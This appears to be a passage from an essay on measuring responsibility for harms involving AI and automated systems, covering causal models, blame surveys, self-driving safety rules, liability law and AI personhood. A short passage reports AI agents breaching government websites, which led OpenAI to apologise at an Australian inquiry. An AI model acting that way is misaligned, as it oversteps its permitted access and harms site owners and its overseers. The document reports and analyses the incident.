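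Adding criticality doesn't bring in intentions or character, because we can work out how critical Ann is from the rules of the game. Asking people how critical she is would be riskier. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, show that judgements of criticality are closely linked to thinking about responsibility, so a model that used them to predict responsibility would be partly circular.

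Everyone on a team like this is trying to win, so there are no bad intentions for people to judge. Agreement between the measure and people's judgements therefore can't show that intention is irrelevant. A researcher could test whether intention matters by adding a player who fails on purpose. Bob's score on the measure would be the same whether he lost the game deliberately or despite doing his best, but few people would blame him equally in both cases.

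### Broken rules and causes

People's judgements about what caused an outcome may differ from those of a causal model. In an experiment Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but academics are supposed to buy their own. A professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. People tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them hadn't taken one.

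In a simple causal model, the professor and the assistant each score 1. Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are, which can distinguish the two because it would have been more normal for the professor not to take the pen.

One explanation of the result is that people first decide whom to blame and then call that person's act the cause. If so, their causal judgements would be a poor standard for testing a causal measure. Hitchcock and Knobe answered this in 2009 with an example in which there is nobody to blame. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is meant to touch it. One day both do, and people still tend to call the red wire the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we look for causes partly to learn where to intervene, and that it usually makes sense to change whatever departed from the norm.

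If they are right, norms are part of our ordinary idea of a cause, so a score that leaves them out will sometimes contradict ordinary causal judgements even if the model has no mistakes.

### Blaming machines

Surveys about machines often ask only about blame. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked separately about eight senses of responsibility. They ran two studies, each with about 200 people in the United States, using real defendants' records from Florida. In the first study, a judge always followed bail advice from an AI program or a human adviser. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

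| Statement about the adviser or decision-maker | Human rating minus AI rating, as adviser | Human rating minus AI rating, as decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has the task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure a good result | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Caused the result | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
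| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Should pay compensation | 0.12 | −0.05 |

The differences for cause, blame, compensation, praise for an adviser, and justification by a decision-maker are too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants treated humans and machines equally mainly by not blaming either very much. Blame and compensation got the lowest ratings of all for both. Other details affected blame more than whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the second study, denying bail instead of granting it lowered blame by 1.13 points, and asking about the defendant's rights instead of further offences raised it by 0.50. A researcher who validated a measure against these ratings would be partly validating it against the wording of the questions.

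The results fit poorly with the capacity view as a description of how people judge. Participants thought the program had less skill than a human, yet they didn't clearly blame it less. Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame with a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, in which people first ask whether the agent caused the harm. But in the same theory, if the harm was unintended, people then ask whether the agent should and could have prevented it. Participants rated the program lower on both points, so the theory seems to predict less blame for it. Perhaps they stopped at the question about causes, or their blame ratings were already too low to fall much further.

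Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, found a clearer difference. In their stories, a car with a main and a second driver kills a pedestrian, and either driver may be a human or a machine. In some, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver should swerve but doesn't, and the second driver fails to step in.

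When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 63 points, from 19 to about 82. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. In a second study, with 382 participants in the comparison, the difference was about 13 points.

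The causal model doesn't predict this difference. When both drivers fail to swerve, either could have saved the pedestrian, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Yet participants gave a machine that was the main driver a rating of 57 when a human was supposed to step in and 68 when another machine was, although the main driver had made the same mistake. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less able doesn't explain the difference either.

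The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Lima and colleagues also mention an experiment by Malle and others in which people blamed robots more than humans for failing to choose the greater overall good. So people may blame a machine more than, less than or about as much as a human, depending on the scenario. All these studies were done before most people had used an AI chatbot, and people may judge machines differently now.

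### When people disagree with a measure

When people disagree with a measure, the people may be wrong, the measure may be wrong, or the measure may be of something other than what people are judging. The students in Tel Aviv misjudged how much weight to give what they saw themselves, and they lost points as a result. For the player who loses on purpose, the measure is wrong if we use it to assign blame. People who knew everything about the case would still distinguish him from a player who did his best, and they could explain why.

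The case of the shared car is harder to interpret. Someone who blames the human more than the machine may think that the machine did less to cause the death, which is false in the story. They may instead think that a human who agreed to watch the road had a duty that no machine can have. That could be true without contradicting the causal score. Or they may be judging the manufacturer, since Awad and colleagues combined the ratings for the car and the company that made it. Participants gave similar answers about blame and causal responsibility, so we can't tell from their ratings which of these explanations is right.

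In a further experiment, researchers could tell half the participants that the manufacturer had known about the fault for a year, and ask all of them to rate only the car. If the car's rating was higher in the group told this, people were probably judging the manufacturer too, because the car behaved the same way in both versions.

Participants can also give identical ratings but mean different things by them. Those in the bail study thought that an AI decision-maker should justify its decisions as much as a human judge should. They may have wanted the judge to defend her reasons and perhaps admit that she was wrong, but the program only to list the facts that affected its decision. Kiener's lorry driver could give the grieving parents such a list without answering for the death.

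We can often settle a dispute about causes by rerunning a system with different advice and seeing what changes, much as we can check a thermometer in freezing water. We can't settle a dispute about blame this way. A capacity theorist could say that the people surveyed are mistaken, and if they are, a larger survey only measures their mistakes more precisely.

Such surveys are also unlikely to support the middle claim, because people generally blame others more for intentional harm. A measure that always matched their judgements would have to take account of intention.

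## Assigning responsibility by rule in law and engineering

Courts and engineers have to make decisions even when people disagree about blame. After a crash involving an automated car, a court has to decide who pays, and long before that an engineer has to decide how the car should behave. Both can use rules that tie responsibility to facts an outsider can check, such as the distance between two cars or who made the product. Many of these rules don't depend on anyone's intention, but someone has to choose which facts count.

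### A formula for careful driving

Tort law requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms that courts clarify case by case, so the standard is hard to program. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, expressed one interpretation of this duty mathematically. They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

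The aim of RSS is that a car should never cause an accident and should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car may still be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a crowded motorway can't stop them from hitting it. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and emergency manoeuvres.

Following distance is the easiest to calculate. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could. The rear car speeds up for a moment before its driver or computer reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance *d* is the smallest gap that would still prevent a collision:

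d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0.

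Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres. If we assume the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 40.3 and the safe distance to 36.3 metres.

| Response time | Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Safe distance | Is a gap of 45 m safe? |
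|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | No |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 81.5 m | No |

At a distance of 45 metres, the rear car must brake if the rule assumes a braking rate of 4, but may carry on if it assumes 6. The threshold is about 4.9. The higher figure lets the car follow more closely, but a car that does so must then brake at 6 in an emergency.

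When the gap is too small, the rear car must brake by at least b once its response time has passed. The front car must not brake harder than B. If they collide, whoever broke these requirements is responsible. An investigator could apply this test from the cars' records without questioning anyone. The verdict would be the same for a computer, a driver who was texting and a driver who had just had a heart attack, though courts would normally excuse the last.

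The RSS rules for pedestrians raise the same problem. If a car enters a running pedestrian's path far enough ahead and the pedestrian runs into it instead of stopping, the pedestrian is responsible. (For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put this distance at about 15 metres, though their figures seem to give about 5.) That may be fair to an adult, but a four-year-old would also be responsible unless someone added an exception. This matters little in a rule for programming cars, but it makes RSS a poor measure of blame.

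### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set the braking rates and other parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. It would be safest to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, but drivers would then have to treat it as if it were already standing still, and traffic would barely move. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

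The rules can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind, which couldn't see the stationary car, hits it. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether we can blame that driver. They prove that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules, but a responsibility gap can appear when somebody breaks them, even if none of the cars learns after it is built.

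RSS has influenced technical standards. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. It also lists IEEE 2846, an engineering standard then in preparation. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the 2022 version of IEEE 2846 sets out assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. Researchers are still developing the model, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that hand over some driving functions to outside services.

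Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, used RSS as one of three standards for judging simulated crashes. They attributed a crash to the automated car if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Each standard is a stipulated model of such a driver, and the three differ mainly in how quickly and how hard the driver brakes. In simulated city traffic, the car was responsible for 88.7 per cent of the crashes under the main model, 79.7 per cent under a Japanese model and 97.1 per cent under RSS. It was responsible for 73.8 per cent of the crashes under all three models.

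Xiao and colleagues take these figures as evidence that their result doesn't depend on one model, and only 2.2 per cent of the crashes were indeed unavoidable under all three. The crashes in the study aren't typical, because the researchers trained the simulator to produce avoidable ones. Even so, in about a quarter of the crashes, whether the car was responsible depended on which imaginary driver it had to match.

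### Liability without fault

The law can go further and make people pay for harm even if they drove, built or supervised with perfect care. Under strict liability, a quarry that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was. The usual justifications are that the quarry profits from the risk and is best placed to reduce or insure against it. Kiener's strict moral answerability also applies without fault, but the party owes an answer rather than money.

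Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Because the doctrine requires a wrong by the employee, it is awkward to apply to software. To hold the firm in the invoice case vicariously liable for a checker's approval, a court would first have to decide that the checker had committed a wrong, perhaps by comparing it with a reasonably careful clerk.

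Product liability avoids this difficulty by looking for a defect in the product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to judge what people are entitled to expect, but it needn't find out what the designers intended.

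The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift could not escape liability just by saying that it didn't know what the lift would do that day. The executive still wouldn't get his money back, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Our firm couldn't use it to recover the £9,000 either, since only human beings can claim. The firm would have to rely on its contracts with the suppliers.

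Sometimes a court has to presume part of the causal link as well. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or its connection with the harm, showing that these are likely can be enough. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. An engineer measuring causal contribution would record an unknown in such a case, but a court has to decide who bears the loss.

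California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with autonomy more directly. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't establish that the defendant had control, and it leaves other defences open, including arguments about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts could therefore still face Matthias's problem as a dispute about foreseeability.

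Under the EU directive, the victim looks up the supply chain, towards the manufacturer, for someone to hold responsible. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues for looking down it, to whoever accepts a service. Nobody has to accept a service just because someone offers it, so on this account whoever accepts it is responsible for doing so. The firm chose to act on the checkers' approvals, so it would be responsible for the payment.

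This is reasonable when the customer can inspect the service and refuse it. Burgess concedes that users often can't refuse much, because they agreed to the terms long ago with little thought, and holds the provider responsible for serious bugs. A bystander harmed by an AI agent hasn't accepted anything, and in that case Burgess holds the agent, and ultimately its owner, responsible.

### A jury's percentages

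Courts can also divide a loss. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and each party pays that share of the compensation. *Benavides v. Tesla* is a recent example. The figures for this case come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on the electric-car website Electrek.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in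 punitive damages.

The jury didn't get 33 per cent from a causal model. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a defective car, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each a score of 1, and the Shapley value would assign half to each, or about $65 million of the compensation. The jury presumably gave the driver a larger share because it thought he had behaved worse.

The punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the total, depend even more on how Tesla behaved. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury had to consider whether the company had consciously disregarded people's safety. As Gervais and Nay point out, courts routinely attribute mental states to companies. Even when a rule starts by dividing fault into percentages, the largest sum can therefore still depend on the defendant's state of mind.

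In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the award only if the court calculated it from Tesla's 33 per cent share of the compensation, which would make it about $129 million. If the court used the full compensation, including the driver's part, the limit would be about $390 million, too high to reduce the award.

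The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Benavides's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to the driver and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

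### Who or what can bear liability

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October 2026 after the company's AI agents had breached government websites, and called the company's response "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. OpenAI was therefore answering for its agents before anyone had settled whether it was liable.

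This requires an organisation that politicians can summon. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime law faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The paper suggests that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

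"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers for practical reasons and can split up. An AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, has a very different bundle. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, and their duty to care for it matters most.

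If Leibo and colleagues are right, we don't need to discover whether an AI system is a person before making it liable, because a society can create that status along with the liability. But a society can also create it for bad reasons. Suppose the supplier of each invoice checker registered the checker as a legal person with £100 in its account. The firm could win its case against the three checkers and collect £300 of its £9,000, while the suppliers paid nothing. Leibo and colleagues mainly have ownerless agents in mind, so they could refuse personhood here, but they would have to decide that protecting the suppliers wasn't a good enough reason to confer it.

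Mingdong He, in *The Responsibility Anchor* (2026), asks what would make a sanction a loss to the system itself. He's answer is a position in the legal system, which he calls a responsibility anchor, with four requirements:

- Identity: the system that suffers the sanction is the one that acted.
- Stake: the system's ability to act depends on the thing that the sanction takes away.
- Enforceability: the authorities can actually impose the sanction.
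- Non-avoidability: the system can't escape it.

The second requirement doesn't involve feelings. Suppose a checker can approve invoices only while it has a licence and money in a registered account. A fine that empties the account stops it from approving invoices, and an auditor can confirm this without deciding whether the checker is conscious. Being unable to approve invoices is a structural state in the sense used here, because it depends only on how the parts of the system are connected.

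A prepaid electricity meter also stops supplying power when the credit runs out, but that doesn't punish the meter. Mingdong He could reply that the aim is to make liability enforceable, not to show that a machine deserves it. In that case the anchor is useful to courts but doesn't support the middle claim about moral responsibility. The person or company that puts money in the account bears at least part of the loss.

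He would disagree with Leibo and colleagues about arresting software. He regards a model's weights, the numbers set in training, as a resource, so seizing them is confiscation rather than a sanction on the system. Anyone with a copy could also run the same model elsewhere. He therefore identifies the system by its registry record and authorised operating unit. This gives the court something definite to act on, but only because the regulator has decided what counts as the same system.

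### Measuring an institution's ability to answer

A company can accept liability and still be unable to explain or correct its system's decisions. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes measuring this by "accountability elasticity", the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its AI system does more work. The article claims that this can be measured without a formula, by imagining that use of the system grows a hundredfold and asking who would review the extra decisions, who could stop the system and who would answer to the people affected.

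Comparing two institutions requires a formula. Suppose a firm goes from 1,000 invoices a month to 100,000 and from two reviewers to ten. In economics, elasticity is usually one percentage change divided by another. The number of reviewers rose by 400 per cent and the number of invoices by 9,900 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.04. For large changes, economists often use logarithms instead, and log 5 divided by log 100 is 0.35. Both figures suggest that the number of reviewers has not kept up with the number of invoices, but the second figure is almost nine times the first.

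The measure is also supposed to cover more than the number of reviewers. The firm might automatically explain every refusal but have nobody who could reverse one, and combining explanation and reversal in a single score would require weights. The measure wouldn't show a poor starting point either. An appeals office that always took five years to reply would have an elasticity of 1 if it grew in step with the number of decisions.

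The measure does not require knowing what anyone thought or intended, since an outsider can count reviewers, appeals and corrections. It also helps to expose reviews that exist only on paper. The article mentions a system at the health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A light on the control panel had seemed to show that a valve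 was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

The invoice firm could create a moral crumple zone with a rule that a clerk must sign off every payment and that whoever signs is responsible. Any auditor could apply the rule, and it makes no reference to intentions. But if the clerk has to sign 2,400 invoices in an eight-hour shift, he has 12 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to compare it with its purchase order. When a false invoice gets through, the firm can immediately identify him from its records as the person responsible under the rule.

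RSS could have the same effect if regulators set the response time too short. A person who needs a full second to react would keep breaking a rule that allowed half a second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guard against this by letting the parameters differ for people and robots.

It is harder to say whether McGee was in a moral crumple zone. He could have kept his eyes on the road, so he had far more control than the clerk. But if Autopilot's marketing led him to trust it too much, making him bear the whole loss would have protected the company that encouraged the mistake. Comparative fault let the jury hold both responsible.

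Before making the clerk responsible, the firm could find out how much control he has. It could time him, look at what his screen shows and see what happens when he refuses an invoice, all without asking what he was thinking.

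## Judging whether a measure is free of value judgements

A firm can time the clerk who signs off its invoices and find that he has 12 seconds for each. It still has to decide whether anyone can fairly blame him for what he misses. People who think responsibility is entirely normative believe that no further measurement could settle this question.

### Whether a description can show who is responsible

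They argue that when we call the clerk morally responsible for a false payment, we imply that some response to him is warranted, such as blame or a demand that he explain himself. But a description of what caused the payment, how the firm works and what the clerk can do doesn't entail that any response is warranted. So someone could accept the whole description and still deny, without contradiction, that he is responsible. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is.

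One could reject the first premise because judging people responsible sounds like describing them, but a slightly different form of the premise still seems to hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to judge people morally responsible is, roughly, to attribute certain powers and capacities to them and to see their behaviour as coming from those powers. The entry distinguishes these powers from causal powers, which even a young child has. We seem to identify the relevant powers by asking which ones make praise or blame appropriate.

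The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that scientific theories don't follow logically from their evidence either. A high temperature doesn't entail that a patient has an infection, but it is evidence of one. In the same way, facts about the clerk could support the judgement that he is to blame. But a doctor can check for the infection with a blood test, whereas it's hard to think of a check on blame that doesn't rely on further moral judgements.

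Naturalists, who think moral properties are part of the natural world, argue that being responsible might be identical with some structural state, even if no analysis of the word "responsible" would reveal it. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and for most of history nobody could have deduced that water was H₂O, yet they are the same substance. If responsibility is likewise identical with a structural state, a measure of that state would be a measure of responsibility, even if Hume is right that moral conclusions can't be deduced from facts alone.

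A weaker version of the reply is only that structure determines responsibility, so two cases with exactly the same structure can't differ in who is responsible. This could be true even of the scientist and the terrorist with the tube of toxins, because their brains presumably differed in ways we could describe without mentioning motives. But we can know that something about a brain determines responsibility without knowing what to measure, just as we can know that a cake's ingredients determine its taste without knowing which one made it bitter.

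Chemists could find out what water is because people already roughly agreed on which samples were water, but people don't agree on which cases involve responsibility, as the dispute over Kiener's lorry driver shows. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem for naturalists in the early 1990s, which we can adapt to the invoice case. Suppose that people in one country apply "responsible" to whoever contributed most to a harm, and people in another apply it to whoever was best able to avoid the harm. Both countries use the word to decide whom to blame. If the word names whatever property governs its use in each country, then an official who calls the careless checker responsible and a foreign colleague who denies it can both be right. Yet they seem to disagree, and they would notice the disagreement if they had to issue a single bill together.

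A naturalist can answer that one country is mistaken about what responsibility is. That might be true, but we would have to argue about which country blames people more fairly to show it. So even if responsibility is identical with a structural state, we need value judgements to find out which state it is.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Many ordinary words, such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel", both describe and evaluate, though the argument so far has treated describing and evaluating as separate. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, explains that applying "thick" concepts such as cruelty involves both an evaluation and a substantial amount of description. "Good" and "right" are thin because they give very little description of the person or act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* treats both kinds as evaluative, though it notes that some writers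 also call wholly descriptive words such as "red" thin.

"Irresponsible" is clearly thick. "Responsible for" is harder to classify, because we say both that a lifeguard was responsible for a rescue and that a loose wire was responsible for a short circuit. Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation in a thick term is part of its meaning or comes from the way people use it. If it comes from use, an auditor could write "responsible: 0.5" and mean only that a checker contributed to the payment. But the checker's supplier will probably take it as an accusation in a dispute over £9,000.

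For measurement, it matters more whether we can separate the description from the evaluation. If we can, "careless" might mean "approves without checking" plus "and that is bad". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a thick term would then guide action only by combining a thin evaluation with a description. An auditor could then measure whether someone approves without checking and leave the evaluation to somebody else.

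Opponents think we can't find the right description without understanding the evaluation. Suppose the auditor defines a careless approval as one that takes less than two seconds. A checker might sensibly spend one second on a £5 invoice from a supplier the firm has used for years, so the auditor adds an exception. But a fraudster could imitate that supplier, so the auditor has to add an exception to the exception. To write each exception, the auditor has to consider how much care the invoice deserved.

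I think the opponents are right about how the auditor builds the list. But once the auditor stops adding to it and publishes it, anyone with a stopwatch can apply it and get the same result. The list still depends on somebody's view of how much care is enough.

### Well-being as a comparison

Researchers who study well-being have the same problem. They report, for example, that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Alexandrova calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. Some psychologists define well-being as a good balance of emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as flourishing. To choose among these definitions, a psychologist has to judge what is good for people.

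The choice of definition can change the result. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later research has questioned the finding about emotions, but if the original result was right, whether high income improves well-being depends on how well-being is defined. Similarly, "the second checker was more responsible for the loss than the first" could be true on one definition of responsibility and false on another.

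Some values influence research without changing what its terms mean. A firm might investigate its checkers because it hates fraud, and might demand strong evidence before accusing a supplier, but neither value changes what "responsible" means in the firm's report.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested in 1961 that social scientists could use a value-laden standard without endorsing it. They would write "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it", and leave readers to decide whether well-being is life satisfaction. An auditor could likewise write that if responsibility is 1/(k+1) in a particular causal model, each checker scores 1/2.

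Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, because somebody still has to choose which "if" to investigate. More choices follow during the research, such as what counts as unhealthy parental involvement. She also thinks that leaving these choices to philosophers or politicians wastes what researchers know. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to orphans in institutions.

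Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, disagrees, arguing that researchers could choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet or because most people in a community accept it. A division of labour need not waste what psychologists know about orphans, since philosophers and politicians would be doing their job badly if they ignored it. A researcher who repeats the "if" in the conclusions does not hide a value judgement or impose one on anybody.

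Peters seems right about researchers who only report their results. But the firm has to bill somebody, and "if responsibility is 1/(k+1), each supplier scores 1/2" doesn't support charging anyone until the firm accepts that responsibility is 1/(k+1), and accepting that is a value judgement.

Alexandrova proposes that researchers state the value judgements behind a measure, check whether the result holds on other reasonable views and, if it doesn't, consult the people concerned. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what mattered to them. The resulting measure combines happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy and educational achievement. She adds, in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, that such research can be legitimate without finding the true theory of well-being.

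If she is right, responsibility could be both measurable and normative. Two statisticians can count children's vaccinations and school attendance and get the same figures, although somebody had to judge that these things matter to a child's well-being. Two auditors could agree about the checkers' scores in the same way. This leaves open whether a measure of blame has to include intention, since a normative measure might include it or leave it out.

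However, the comparison with well-being has limits. The Office for National Statistics could settle arguments by including as many items as was practical, and nobody had to pay for a low score. When a false invoice costs £9,000, someone else must pay whatever one supplier avoids, so each supplier has a reason to argue for the definition that suits it. Consulting the suppliers is fair but less likely to produce agreement.

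### An audit of two checkers

An auditor can adapt Alexandrova's rules to a measure of responsibility with five questions:

- **Outcome:** what harm does the measure count?
- **Alternatives:** what could each party have done instead?
- **Baseline:** what standard of conduct does the measure compare each party with?
- **Knowledge:** does it use what the party knew, or what it should have known?
- **Threshold:** how high must a score be before somebody has to answer or pay?

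For each question, the auditor should find out who chose the answer, whether they had anything to gain from it, and whether another defensible answer would reverse the ranking.

Suppose two checkers work separately for a year. Checker A approves 30 false invoices worth £3,000 in total, and checker B approves 10 worth £20,000. Some of A's invoices arrived after it had reached its software's daily limit on refusals, although it could still have sent them to a clerk.

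| Choice | Answer that makes A more responsible | Answer that makes B more responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | False invoices paid: A 30, B 10 | Money lost: A £3,000, B £20,000 |
| Alternatives | Refusing the invoice or sending it to a clerk: A 30, B 10 | Only refusing the invoice: A 5, B 10 |
| Baseline | A checker that makes no mistakes: A 30 more, B 10 more | An average checker given the same invoices, which would have approved 40 of A's and 5 of B's: A 10 fewer, B 5 more |
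| Knowledge | Flaws the checker could have found by opening the purchase order: A 30, B 10 | Flaws visible on the invoice itself: A 4, B 8 |

Changing any one of the four choices reverses the ranking, even though nobody disputes what either checker did. The threshold determines who has to pay, but it can't reverse a ranking. If the firm charges suppliers for more than 5 false payments a year, both have to pay, but if it raises the threshold to 20, only A's supplier does.

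If A had come out worse under every defensible definition, the firm could have said so with some confidence. In this case, it should report that the ranking depends on the definition, and explain which definition it used for the bill and why.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, N determines how far the burden of acting well excuses a party, so an auditor should ask who set it. The auditor should also ask who set the braking rates in RSS. If a measure relies on people's judgements about causes, the auditor should ask which norms influenced those judgements, since people tend to see whoever broke a rule as the cause.

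The word "defensible" is a weak point of the checklist. If A's supplier proposed counting only the invoices that arrived on Tuesdays, the auditor could easily reject that. The auditor would find it harder to decide whether the daily limit on refusals is a fair excuse, given that A could have asked a clerk. So the audit also relies on value judgements, though the firm can learn from it which ones affect the bill.

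### What the score measures, and how to improve it dishonestly

A ranking might stay the same however the checklist is changed and still not be a ranking of responsibility. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply construct validity, an idea from social science, to computing. They point out that many computer systems use things we can observe, such as arrests, to infer quantities nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of committing another crime.

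Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking that a measure covers everything that belongs to the concept, agrees with other measures of the same thing, and doesn't just follow some other quantity. For example, if the checkers' scores rose and fell exactly with the number of invoices they handled, the scores would probably be measuring workload.

Agreement with other measures can be misleading. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that researchers test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and leave out philosophical work on what well-being is. Two measures of causal contribution could agree perfectly even if neither measured blame.

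Wallach, Jacobs and other researchers extended this approach to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate the broad concept, a precise statement of it, the test and the resulting scores. Anyone who goes straight from "responsibility" to a set of test invoices skips the precise statement. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models and found weaknesses in what the tests measured and how they scored it, which undermined the conclusions people drew from them.

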